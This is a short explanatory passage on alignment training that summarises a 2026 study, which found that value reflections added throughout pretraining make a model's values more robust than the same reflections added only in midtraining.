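Starting earlier may also make values more robust. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person reflections on values to about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. A model trained on these reflections throughout pretraining followed the written values better, and made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, than one trained on them only in midtraining. The gap on the dilemmas was about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion weights and 19 for models with 3 billion, which also had five times as much training data. Midtraining alone was enough to protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. To change values more deeply, a developer may have to choose them before pretraining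 starts.
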